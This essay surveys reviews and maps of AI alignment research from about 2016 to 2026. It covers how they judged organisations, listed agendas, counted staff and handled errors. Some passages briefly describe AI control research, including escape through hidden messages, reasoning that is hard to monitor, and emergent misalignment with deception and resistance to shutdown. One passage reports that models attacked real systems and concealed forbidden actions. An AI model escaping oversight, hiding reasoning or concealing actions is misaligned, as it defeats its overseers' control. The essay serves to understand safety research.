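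Larks could also miss public work. A reader of the 2021 review asked why neither it nor the previous one mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy. MIRI had named the theory one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. Larks replied that on reflection it did seem to belong to MIRI. A donor who relied on the 2020 review alone would have judged MIRI's output that year without counting this work.

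Reviewers also had some choice in what to count as output. In 2017 MIRI listed results on its discussion site among its main achievements of the year. Larks treated them as work in progress and waited for finished papers. He acknowledged that MIRI's year looked poor because he counted only papers, and that its research might have been speeding up if the posts were included.

Larks gave little credit for outreach, because he could not tell who deserved it and he expected progress to come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. He thought that campaigning to the public for regulation probably did harm. A donor who disagreed would have needed a quite different ranking. He also said that strategy papers, such as those on how governments or companies might behave as AI advances, rarely added much to what he already believed.

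One participant in the discussion of *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* gave him some support on that last point. They considered strategy research important but had learned little from most of the strategy papers they read, and more often gained something from technical ones. They made an exception for some early work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and suspected that useful strategy research is extremely difficult. Larks found his own preference awkward because, as a non-expert, he could judge an essay about strategy much more easily than a theorem, and so was most confident in his judgement of the papers he valued least.

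### Where he gave, and why he hid it

Larks had no formula for the last step, weighing all this up. In 2017 he wrote that he had once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science.

Larks's 2016 list of the year's most valuable research had five entries. MIRI produced two of them and contributed to a third. FHI worked with DeepMind on the fourth, about how to interrupt an AI system safely, and the fifth, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from none of the charities. That year MIRI spent about $1.75 million and FHI about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly, but he thought MIRI's was less replaceable and would matter more if MIRI was right. He gave to both, with somewhat more for MIRI, though another donor could have agreed with all these judgements and still favoured FHI.

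The first two and last two reviews show how much both the field and his choices changed:

| Review | Organisations covered | Where Larks decided to give |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14, several in only a few lines | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller sum to GCRI |
| 2017 | 9, of which FHI asked him not to assess it | Significant sums to MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller one to AI Impacts |
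| 2020 | At least 20 | A significant sum to CHAI; the Long-Term Future Fund; probably BERI |
| 2021 | 31, including 8 funders and support groups | The Long-Term Future Fund |

The comparison with budgets visibly affected Larks's choices in 2017. On quality alone, GCRI would have been an unlikely choice alongside MIRI, whose best work had greatly impressed him. But GCRI had spent about $117,000, which he found shockingly low for the amount it had published, while MIRI had spent about 16 times as much.

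By 2020 Larks was also choosing funders and support organisations. He liked BERI because it could strengthen university research while keeping researchers focused on safety, whereas direct grants might let them lose sight of it. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and makes grants, many to individuals and small projects. Larks knew of no other practical way for a small donor to support them, although he would have preferred the fund to exclude organisations big enough to raise their own money.

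Larks printed these decisions in rot13, a simple code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV". Applying the code again restores the original text, and many websites can do this. He wanted readers to weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions before they saw his. In 2017 he had worried that the field depended too much on a single grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, however good that person was, and he did not want donors to defer to a single reviewer either.

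The code had a limited effect, because anyone who skipped to the end could decode the answer within a minute. Larks also gave his opinions of individual papers and organisations in plain English throughout the review, so a reader who never decoded the ending would still have had a good idea of what he favoured.

### The 2021 choice

In 2021 Larks for the first time asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would be most excited to see funded. People in the field know things about their colleagues' plans and abilities that never appear in a paper, and this was an easy way to use that knowledge. The Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. A distant second was the general sentiment that donors should support something that seemed underfunded.

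Larks considered the result significant evidence in the fund's favour, but he listed several possible biases. People are more likely to name organisations that are well known and socially central. Some declined to answer, and he thought he should have told them that he would publish only combined results. Those who knew him better were probably more willing to reply. Some respondents may also have hoped for a grant from the fund, but he doubted that this mattered much, because each could expect only a small share of the extra money. A fund is also an easy answer because naming it spares an organisation from choosing among its peers. Larks gave the ranking without vote counts, so readers could not see the margin.

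Some other evidence suggested that informed people rated the Long-Term Future Fund highly. That year it received $2.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest grant from that funder, which combines the views of many evaluators. Larks calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund had awarded about $4.96 million in 2021, and that 85% of the money had gone to grants he would have made.

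Larks was much less happy with what the fund told its donors. When he checked its website in December, the payment total was about eight months and 55 grants out of date, and several temporary managers were not listed. The fund had also begun to let people apply anonymously. Larks understood why applicants might want this, but it left outside donors less able to check how the fund used their money.

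He chose the fund anyway, with BERI as his probable second pick. He valued the fund's support for independent researchers so highly that he wanted it to have more money than it needed, because skilled people could then count on making a career of its grants. He explained that, despite the fund's poor disclosure, what it had shown him privately was adequate. That is a reasonable basis for a personal decision, but it departed from his own method. Readers without inside contacts, for whom he had started the reviews, could not see the information that had reassured him.

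Readers also had to take Larks's impartiality on trust. In 2016 he had criticised Open Philanthropy for having close personal ties to MIRI while evaluating it, and for giving low priority to avoiding such conflicts. His earlier reviews listed his own connections, such as having been a summer fellow at MIRI, and in 2020 he disclosed that his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he wrote that he had acquired many conflicts of interest, and that another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all individually. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict concerning any organisation in the review, and said that his donation was not a recommendation.

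This disclosure applied equally to all 31 organisations, so readers couldn't use it, as they normally would, to decide which of his judgements to discount. They could still use the parts they could check, such as the budgets and the papers. But few donors would have read dozens of papers to find out whether he had been fair, and the reviews were useful to them because he had done that reading.

It would have been hard to find someone with no conflicts of interest. Larks noted that Open Philanthropy supplied so much of the field's money that almost anyone able to assess it independently had received a grant from it or might want one in future.

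### Fewer places to give

In 2016, none of the organisations that Larks asked to review his draft told him they didn't need more donations. By 2021, many organisations didn't. MIRI was not running a fundraiser. The Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, both new that year, were not looking for donations, and neither was GovAI, an Oxford group that studies how to govern AI. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy alone had spent about $68.5 million on AI during the year, so a donor with a few thousand dollars was unlikely to find an excellent group short of funds.

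A growing share of the best research was also coming from companies. Larks was pleased that DeepMind had such a productive team, but a donor cannot usefully give money to Google. Comparing the quality of DeepMind and MIRI papers still helped people learn about the field. It became less useful each year for guiding donations, because the organisations that did best were often the ones that a donation could not help. In his entries on OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, he suggested that readers consider working there instead of donating.

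## How did the shallow reviews list live agendas?

Larks published no more reviews after 2021. In November 2023 Gavin Leech, a forecaster and the founder of the research firm Arb, published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) with a collaborator who goes by Stag. They tried to list every agenda in technical AI safety that anyone was actively pursuing, rather than judge organisations for donors. They knew the review was too long to read from start to finish, and expected people to search it, for example to find out what became of an exciting idea they had heard at a conference, or roughly how many people work on a subject.

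### Who made the reviews, and who paid

Leech and Stag worked on the first review without pay, then tried and failed to get money for it afterwards. They asked a couple of dozen researchers to check their summaries. The review covered many of these researchers' own agendas, so they could catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, but they also had an interest in how their work was presented.

Larks had ended with a general warning about conflicts of interest, but Leech listed his, so readers who suspected favouritism knew which entries to check. He often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which has two entries in the review, and he had worked with the team behind another agenda. CHAI had once bought him a burrito, and Lightspeed Grants, which funded several of the people listed, had given money to Arb.

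For the second edition, Leech (2024) sought funding for one of three versions on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. For $8,000, the team would spend 80 hours skimming everything, reuse the old categories and rely on readers to correct mistakes in the comments. For $13,000, it would put much more effort into verifying details, and for $17,000, it would also cover academic work and write a version for policy people. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, paid for the cheapest version. He expected it to have more errors than the others, but thought readers would find most of them and that even a more expensive review would have some.

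The project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy decided to add $5,000, and a private donor offered to cover the rest. Leech and Stag recruited David Mathers and a writer who goes by jordinne, as well as Stephen McAleese, who later estimated the size of the field. They published *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* on 29 December 2024.

### What "shallow" meant

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes itself as shallow because it was written by people who were not specialists in almost any of the subjects and who spent only about an hour on each entry. (*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* took about two hours per entry.) In an hour, a person can find a group's announcement, skim its recent papers and look up a grant, but can't work out whether its main argument holds. A comment on the first review suggests how long a deeper treatment would take.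 The commenter had written up an opinion of someone else's agenda about three times, and each had taken something like 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly, without resolving it.

"Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" does not comment on quality. A commenter had told the reviewers not to do it at all, because its length would make people think there had been a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed, but warned readers that activity is not the same as progress.

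In 2023, the review listed any agenda that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently been working on, so it included very small projects. Steve Byrnes, working alone on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, got the same kind of entry as an OpenAI team with about 30 people and roughly $100 million worth of computing power. This helps coordination because researchers in the field have probably heard of OpenAI's plans but are less likely to know about small projects. But the review could also miss agendas Leech hadn't heard of, and he wrote that he didn't go to parties and was probably a couple of months behind.

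Leech first wanted to cover only alignment in the strict sense. He widened the scope to technical safety after people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including tests of what AI systems can do, which help with safety but do not align anything. He still left out secret research, as well as governance and advocacy, which he thought got enough attention. He also did not look for work by academics and ordinary AI laboratories who don't describe it as alignment.

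A reader of the 2023 review objected to that last omission, pointing to 16 academic projects that had each received between $250,000 and $800,000 from the US National Science Foundation under a programme on the safety of learning systems. Leech replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing anything relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. The reader had looked at the abstracts and thought most of the projects were potentially relevant, adding that Open Philanthropy, a partner in the programme, was unlikely to choose many irrelevant ones. The 2024 review has an entry for the foundation's collaboration with Open Philanthropy, which granted $18 million that year. The entry names two people, including Li.

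The 2024 review again excluded governance and described this as a larger omission than before. MIRI, which had turned to policy work, was therefore mostly out of scope. The review also left out exploratory research that nobody had yet written up as a plan.

### What an entry contains

Most entries follow a fixed template. The table paraphrases the entries on Redwood Research's "control" agenda from both years. Researchers who work on control assume that an AI system may be trying to cause harm and look for ways to use it safely anyway.

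| Field | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | Test the people and procedures around an AI model instead of the model. Secretly swap in a model built to misbehave, and see whether the safeguards catch it before it causes a catastrophe. | Much the same |
| Theory of change | Prevent high-stakes failures by automating the risk assessment of plans for testing and using AI. | The same |
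| Some names | Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Kshitij Sachan | The same three and Alex Mallen |
| Estimated FTEs | "10?" | 9 |
| Some outputs that year | One long post, with another in progress | Five items, including the paper *AI Control* |
| Critiques | One of Redwood in general | The same, and one by another writer |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
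| Money | $5.3 million for all of Redwood in the previous year | $6.4 million in publicly announced funding for 2023–4 |
| Alignment problem addressed | (no such field) | A confined AI system might escape, for instance by sending hidden messages or tricking people |
| Target case | (no such field) | Worst case |
| Broad approach | (no such field) | Engineering and behavioural |

A newcomer can learn from the summary what the work involves, and from the theory of change why some people think it would make AI safer. The critiques give some standing objections, which are useful to know before spending a year on the subject. In this entry, the only critique from 2023 was about the organisation, so a newcomer would have had to look elsewhere for objections to the idea of control.

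Researchers planning a project can use the outputs to check what others have finished, and the names to find out whom to ask about the rest. The 2023 entry also mentions a post that Redwood had not yet published. Shah could rarely give advance notice of unpublished work in his newsletter, but Leech and Stag drew partly on private correspondence. The imaginary Berkeley team testing for flattery could search either review for "sycophancy", the field's usual word for it, and find an entry on indirect ways of detecting deception, with the names of people who study it.

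The theory of change can also reveal conflicts between agendas, such as the one between monitoring a model's reasoning and training that reasoning. The 2023 review describes an Anthropic agenda to make models write out their actual reasoning, then penalise or get rid of those whose reasoning looks dangerous. The 2024 review lists a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo to leave part of a model's written reasoning free of such training, so that the model has no incentive to hide what it is thinking.

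Funders can see who already supports an agenda and how many people work on it, but the money field is harder to use. Redwood's second entry in 2023, on detecting when a model tampers with measurements, lists the same $5.3 million as its first, so a funder who added up the column would count Redwood's budget twice. Anthropic's 2024 entry lists $4 billion and notes that the share spent on safety is unknown. The reviews were meant to show funders quickly what others had already paid for and how much, but the 2024 review concedes that this "proves to be hard".

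The 2023 template also had a field for five criteria that Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed for judging a project, such as whether it can keep secrets and whether it is committed to the common good. Leech entered a question mark every time, to remind readers how little people in AI alignment know about one another. The 2024 review dropped the field because the point had been made and it was clutter.

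Readers helped decide how the 2023 review listed work on control. One reader pointed out that it had missed the agenda of surrounding an untrusted model with filters, monitors and weaker but trusted models, so that the untrusted model is less likely to get away with misbehaviour. Leech liked the suggestion and thought the agenda resembled Redwood's tests. A Redwood employee explained that the organisation saw the tests and the safeguards as parts of a single method. The first reader replied that they still had distinct uses, because the tests were for checking whether a model is safe and the safeguards were for making it safer to use. Leech added a separate entry for the safeguards, with a note that Redwood considered both the same initiative. Anyone measuring the field by counting entries would therefore have counted Redwood's project twice.

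### What changed in 2024

The authors relied less than before on what they happened to have heard. They collected relevant papers from arXiv and machine learning conferences. They also gathered every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma, the site's score from readers' votes. They especially wanted to find research that never appears on the forums. For example, the review lists Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who study how simple neural networks learn, mainly to learn about biology. The theory of change is that someone else will use the results for something related to safety. The authors warned that they had probably still missed academic work, which is hard to discover. They still chose what to include by "vibes", or whether it seemed relevant to them.

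"Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" started with the 2023 list and moved every agenda without public output in 2024 out of the main list. Agendas known to be inactive went into a "Graveyard", which the 2023 review also had, in an appendix. The 2024 review added a short list of agendas that had published nothing that year but might still be active, including the Anthropic agenda on written reasoning.

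This made the test for a live agenda stricter in one respect. In 2023 an agenda counted if somebody was working on it, but now somebody also had to have published something the authors could find. At first they left out Byrnes, who had been in the 2023 review, but they put him back after he mentioned this in the comments and linked to a new post about his year's work.

The first Graveyard listed mostly ideas, including logical inductors, the subject of the MIRI paper that had so impressed Larks in 2016. It sometimes recorded what an idea had turned into, such as debate, which people now called "critiques". Because the field's vocabulary is inconsistent, this helps a newcomer who has read the 2018 paper on debate know what to search for next. The 2024 list consists mainly of groups and people, including FHI and 14 researchers under the heading "Old-school OpenAI". Neither list generally explains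 why the work stopped, so a researcher who wants to revive an old idea cannot tell whether it failed or the money ran out.

Deciding whether an agenda is dead can also be hard. The 2024 review listed only "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team as dead. The team had planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research. A reader asked whether the team was gone too, since the press had reported that OpenAI had dissolved it and its leaders had left. One of the review's authors replied that the agenda was still alive elsewhere in the community, and the reader agreed.

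### Three new labels

The authors also gave each full entry in the 2024 review up to three labels, which let readers compare agendas from different parts of the list. The first label is their guess at which of a set of alignment problems the agenda would help to solve if it succeeded. The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which David Dalrymple (davidad) published in August 2023. One is that human values are hard to specify, and another is that a superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it.

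Dalrymple wrote the list to explain how his own research proposal would deal with each problem, so it is less neutral than it may appear. The website for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes the problems as "noncanonical" and as belonging to one view of the field. Labelling agendas with these problems works poorly for people who reject that view. The 2024 entry on training models with human feedback, the most common method in the industry, lists no problem and notes that the agenda implicitly questions the framing. The entry on testing models for dangerous abilities lists "none", because such tests measure a risk without reducing it.

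The authors took the other two labels from a three-by-three grid by Richard Ngo, who had earlier written for Shah's newsletter. The target case is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to be needed:

- **Optimistic case:** a model's written reasoning is faithful, deception is difficult for it, and dangerous abilities are harder to create than alignment.
- **Worst case:** models commonly seek power, send hidden messages and deceive people without having practised.
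- **Pessimistic case:** anything between these two.

"Pessimistic" is therefore the middle category, which someone sorting the spreadsheet without reading the method section could easily get wrong.

An agenda's broad approach is the kind of work it involves. Engineering work repeatedly adjusts a model's outputs. Behavioural work studies how those outputs depend on the inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside the model. The reviews added a fourth approach, mathematics and philosophy, for research that supplies concepts to the other three.

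The target case is probably the most useful label for spotting work at cross-purposes. Shah had said that many agendas make sense only in some possible futures, and this label shows which futures the reviewers thought an agenda was for. A researcher who wants to combine an optimistic-case method with a worst-case one therefore has a reason to check whether the two methods' assumptions are compatible. But two agendas with the same label can still conflict, and the label is the reviewers' guess, which may be wrong.

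Alex Altair, who works on mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency, corrected two of those guesses in the comments on the 2024 review. The reviewers had labelled his agenda worst-case, but he said it was definitely not worst-case and was closer to pessimistic. They had also matched it to one of Dalrymple's problems, whereas he hoped to help people understand the problems in general. They changed both. Someone who works on using AI to improve collective decisions said this research was meant for every level of difficulty, not just the optimistic one, but that entry still has the optimistic label.

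### How reliable were the entries?

Leech and Stag wrote in 2023 that nobody, including them, had read all the material and that the review probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. They invited corrections. Ten errors would be a low rate for about 55 main entries with up to nine fields each, but they gave ten as a minimum. Readers on LessWrong pointed out about ten errors of fact or classification, and some omissions.

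The entry for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda listed three to six people, but the agenda had about two full-time employees and another major contributor. The entry also omitted two of its funders. Another researcher found that the review listed a $68,000 grant from Lightspeed Grants, which had turned the application down. Leech had heard that another funder, whose software Lightspeed used, had posted the list of grants too early. About a week later, the researcher reported that Lightspeed now planned to give the grant because the donor Jaan Tallinn had increased the amount he was distributing through Lightspeed. Lightspeed had not yet received the money and warned that the amount might change.

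Some of the disputes were about words. One reader was surprised to find no mention of iterated amplification, a well-known proposal for training AI systems with the help of other AI systems. Leech replied that it was listed under its abbreviation, "IDA", so a search for the full name would miss it. The same reader objected to the term "prosaic alignment", which the review had used for ordinary training methods. Paul Christiano had coined the term to mean the alignment of prosaic AI, meaning systems built with roughly today's techniques. In 2024 the review renamed the category "iterative alignment" and acknowledged Christiano's original meaning in a footnote.

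That category covers more people than any other, but its theory of change is the least certain. The 2023 review at first found no one in the industry who had stated one, so it inferred what a person would have to believe for the approach to be enough. These assumptions included that progress is smooth, that models do not acquire goals of their own in training, and that deception is hard for them. The review labelled them "imputed" because they were not the official position of OpenAI or Anthropic. Many other theories of change are safer to rely on because they quote the researchers. A group studying game theory for AI systems submitted the critique that its own theory of change was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

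The staffing estimates are too rough for most comparisons. In 2024 many entries give a range of 1–10 or 10–50 FTEs, and one gives 10–100. A funder can see from a range of 1–10 that an agenda is small, but not whether it would end if one person left. The estimates also depend on who was counted. Iterative alignment is listed at more than 1,000 FTEs, while McAleese later estimated only about 600 for all technical safety work in 2025. The larger figure presumably includes many people at AI companies who train models to be useful and would not call themselves safety researchers. The entry for another OpenAI team lists 80 staff, with the caveat that many of them work on things like preventing bad language and copyright violations.

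Nanda was partly right to expect that readers would find the errors. Their comments led to many corrections, which the authors usually made promptly, but a correction did not always last. In 2023 a reader pointed out that a comment by Nate Soares, listed as a critique of Dalrymple's proposal, was really a summary of it. The authors built the 2024 review from the previous year's list, and the comment was listed as a critique again. The reader pasted the same correction under the new review. Another reader noticed that the 2024 spreadsheet had two nearly identical rows for one organisation, under "Center for AI Safety" and "CAIS".

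Leech had also hoped to get more than half of the people covered in 2024 to approve their entries. The published method mentions only that some reviewers commented on the draft, and the authors thank 14 people for comments. After publication, corrections came from readers of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum who cared enough to write. The academics the new searches were meant to find are less likely to read either site, so mistakes about their work were more likely to go uncorrected.

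## What do the maps show about how agendas were organised?

The reviews and maps differ in what they count as one item. Shah filed single papers and posts under topics, Larks sorted a year's papers by organisation, and the shallow reviews list agendas. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, came out between the last of Larks's reviews and the first shallow review, and is organised mostly by team. Its table has a row for each of 24 teams, researchers and projects, giving the problem each was working on, its approach and its size.

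Larsen did most of the writing, and the document took about 75 hours. A section on each team follows the table, and usually explains what the team does, guesses at its reasons and adds an opinion. Those reasons were hard to establish from outside. The document puts question marks beside the problems that Anthropic and Redwood were supposedly trying to solve, and Larsen admitted being unsure why David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge had chosen its research directions.

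The opinions also show that a judgement of an agenda can depend a lot on when one expects AGI. Larsen's median guess was about ten years, so Larsen gave theories like infra-Bayesianism less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, but would have been a lot more optimistic with more time. Lifland, whose median was 25 to 30 years, was a bit more positive than Larsen about a project on how to do science in a field that may get only one attempt. Two donors who agree on the quality of a piece of research could still disagree about funding it because they expect AGI at different times.

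### Debate in four overviews

All these kinds of overview include the proposal to have two AI systems debate while a human judges. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda wrote that the proposal assumes the two debaters are evenly matched and that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If both assumptions hold, the winner should be telling the truth even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge.

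In 2018, Shah's newsletter covered debate first through a paper and then through a forum user's trial of the game, with the paper listed as a prerequisite. This is a good way to follow an argument, because each entry links a claim to a response, but the entries do not show who was working on debate or whether anyone still was.

Larks credited papers to the first author's organisation, so the 2018 paper belongs under OpenAI, where Geoffrey Irving then worked. By 2022 Irving was working on debate at DeepMind, and the same rule would credit any later papers with him as first author to DeepMind. This grouping helps readers compare OpenAI with DeepMind, but anyone following progress on debate has to look under both companies.

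Larsen and Lifland's section on DeepMind covers debate in one sentence, which names Irving. Their table includes debate among several DeepMind approaches and lists the company's two alignment teams as having 20 to 25 people in total. A reader learns whom to ask about debate, but not how many people were working on it.

The 2023 shallow review listed debate among both dead and live agendas. Its companion page, *Appendices to the live agendas*, put debate in the Graveyard, with a note that people now called it "Critiques" and "ERO" (externalised reasoning oversight, which means having a model reason in readable language and checking what it writes). The main list summarised a collaboration between Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0". It also had an entry for Irving's team at DeepMind, with a question mark for its outputs, and included a DeepMind paper on a more efficient form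 of debate under the entry for the company's other alignment team.

Work on debate was still scattered a year later. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists one paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, under two agendas. In the 2025 edition, Arb Research gave debate its own entry, with six outputs. The entry's theory of change is almost word for word the one the 2023 review gave for Irving's team. So a reader who followed only the name would have seen debate disappear in 2023 and return in 2025, although researchers had published on it in between.

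### New headings and new research

The shallow reviews changed their main categories between editions. The table puts the closest equivalents in the same row:

| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
| | | Evals |
| Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| | Safety by design | Safety by construction |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
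| Theory | Theory | Theory |
| | | Multi-agent first |
| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs |

Much of the difference comes from the reviewers. In 2025 they replaced the split between understanding a model and controlling it with a split between white-box methods, which look inside the model, and black-box methods, which mostly work with its inputs and outputs. A change of category can have little to do with the research itself. For example, activation engineering steers a model's answers by altering its internal signals as it runs. The 2023 review listed it under both understanding and control, with the same outputs each time. The 2024 review listed it under control, and the 2025 review listed it under white-box safety. The 2025 review also has an entry on steering models by manipulating their internal representations, but files it under black-box safety.

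Work on mathematical guarantees moved even further. In 2023 the review had two small entries under Theory, for projects that would let an AI system act only when someone could formally verify that the action was safe. Leech hoped the two would merge. In 2024 they were part of a single agenda under "Control the thing", with several teams and 10 to 50 people, and in 2025 the agenda moved to "Safety by construction". The research did grow and form a joint agenda, but the reviewers chose which category to put it in.

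The new "Multi-agent first" heading is also a mixture of six agendas, including one on building civic principles into AI systems. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, who study game theory for AI systems, were listed under Theory in 2023 and under this heading in 2025.

Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of new research. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The 2025 review calls this research a new agenda and lists 17 outputs.

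For older agendas, the number of outputs is a poor guide to growth because the reviewers searched harder each year. The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have raised the 2024 total to only about 360. Most of the remaining rise probably comes from the more thorough search. An agenda's share of the links roughly corrects for this. Work on control went from five listed outputs in 2024 to 22 in 2025, or from under 2% of the links to almost 3%. That suggests real growth, though five is a small starting number.

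The 2025 review gave tests of AI systems, or "evals", their own main category because there were so many of them. It lists 183 outputs across 12 kinds of test. The 2023 review had two main entries for this work, one for tests of what models can do and one for attempts to make them misbehave. Some of the 12 kinds are finer divisions of those two entries, but others reflect concerns that had become more pressing, such as whether a model underperforms on purpose when it detects a test.

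### Had everything changed in five years?

Leech wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, except at the level of vague themes such as "ontology identification", the study of how an AI system represents the world. The Graveyard is a good test of this claim because it lists the agendas that had supposedly disappeared.

The list has 17 entries, and at least nine of them point to work that continued. Iterated amplification, which had its own heading in the 2018 newsletter, had turned into critiques and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Research on limiting an AI system's side effects had become "power aversion". According to the list, "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, had become widespread rather than died out, since nearly all work on language models now fell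 under it. The list gives no successor for logical inductors and a few others.

The Graveyard is also inconsistent with the main list. It includes "provably beneficial artificial intelligence", Stuart Russell's programme at CHAI for building systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Yet the main list has a live entry for CHAI's research on reward learning, which it describes as aiming to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". That approach was well under way in 2018, and the 2025 review still lists it under "assistance games".

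So Leech was mostly right about the names but much less so about the ideas. Even specific proposals with their own papers and critics, such as debate and reward learning, lasted. Leech's claim could have misled a newcomer in 2023 by suggesting that papers from 2018 were only of historical interest. A researcher planning work on "critiques" would have had good reason to read the debate papers first.

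Leech suspected that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028. By 2025, seven entries had kept exactly the same name, including natural abstractions, mild optimisation and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Others had survived under new names. For example, Steve Byrnes's work on social instincts was now "brainlike-AGI safety". Cyborgism, which pairs human researchers with language models, no longer had its own entry in the main list. A missing entry is only weak evidence that work has stopped, since the first version of the 2024 list left Byrnes out by accident.

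An unchanged agenda name is also weak evidence that the work is the same. "Supervising AIs improving AIs" kept its summary from 2023 to 2024, but only one of the four researchers listed in 2023 was listed again in 2024.

### One team, two agendas

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. The 2023 review describes its ambitious form as an attempt to find the circuits for everything a model does. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step in a computation. With a complete set of circuits, researchers could work out whether a model would do anything bad, and then edit or delete it. Anthropic was one of the main companies pursuing this.

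In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it has also taken up research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

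One reason Lindsey gives is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

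An overview that lists teams could have an identical row for this team in 2024 and 2026, because its name and employer are the same, even though its theory of change is different. Its main goal used to be a full account of a model's circuits, which it would then use to judge whether the model was safe. It now aims to use partial understanding to catch and explain bad behaviour as it happens, though some of the tools may be the same.

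Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AGI going well, choosing those where it had a comparative advantage. The 2025 review included the piece even though it was published on 1 December 2025, the day after the cut-off. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) treats this kind of research as a separate agenda with 30 to 60 full-time equivalents.

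The reviewers made the shift visible by splitting interpretability according to its aims, but their lists of papers lag behind it. The 2025 review lists three outputs for pragmatic interpretability, 33 for reverse engineering, and 44 for sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Those papers mostly reflect decisions researchers made a year or more earlier. A newcomer who chose a subject by its number of recent papers could join an area as its largest teams were leaving.

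Readers could also make the opposite mistake of staying out of an area after people had left it. In 2023 Leech suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models, probably had enough people. Someone who took that advice but still believed in the ambitious version would have had reason to reconsider by the end of 2026, because two of the teams working on it had moved to other things.

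### Where people worked

The shallow reviews are the only one of these overviews to estimate staff by agenda. These are some of the figures from 2023, with the reviewers' question marks:

| Entry | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Tuning model outputs ("prosaic alignment") | about 1,000 |
| Ambitious interpretability | 80? |
| Tests of models' abilities | about 63 |
| DeepMind's alignment team | about 40 |
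| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 30? |
| Redwood's tests of control | 10? |
| Natural abstractions | 2? |
| Steve Byrnes's work on social instincts | 1 |

Natural abstractions is the hypothesis that many kinds of mind arrive at similar concepts, so that an AI system would probably know what people mean by a word like "love".

Besides tuning model outputs, 38 entries in the main list have a headcount. They total about 440 people, less than half the figure for tuning alone, and half of them have five people or fewer. Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, had described the same pattern in a comment that Larsen and Lifland included in their overview. He saw many people pursuing a few agendas, largely interpretability and training on human feedback, and many other agendas pursued only by individuals or teams of two or three. He thought many of the ideas in these smaller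 agendas deserved more people but lacked an institution to support them.

The size of the gap depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In 2024 the reviewers called tuning model outputs a "non-agenda". Without it, ambitious interpretability was the largest entry, with nearly a fifth of the remaining people.

The total of 440 could be too high or too low. Some people are counted more than once, since activation engineering has one estimate of about 15 people under interpretability and another of about 20 under control. Twelve entries have a question mark instead of a number, including CHAI's work on reward learning, although Larsen and Lifland had put CHAI at about 20 people a year earlier. Their task was easier because they were counting people by organisation, and organisations have staff lists. Counting people by agenda requires deciding how researchers with several interests divide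 their time.

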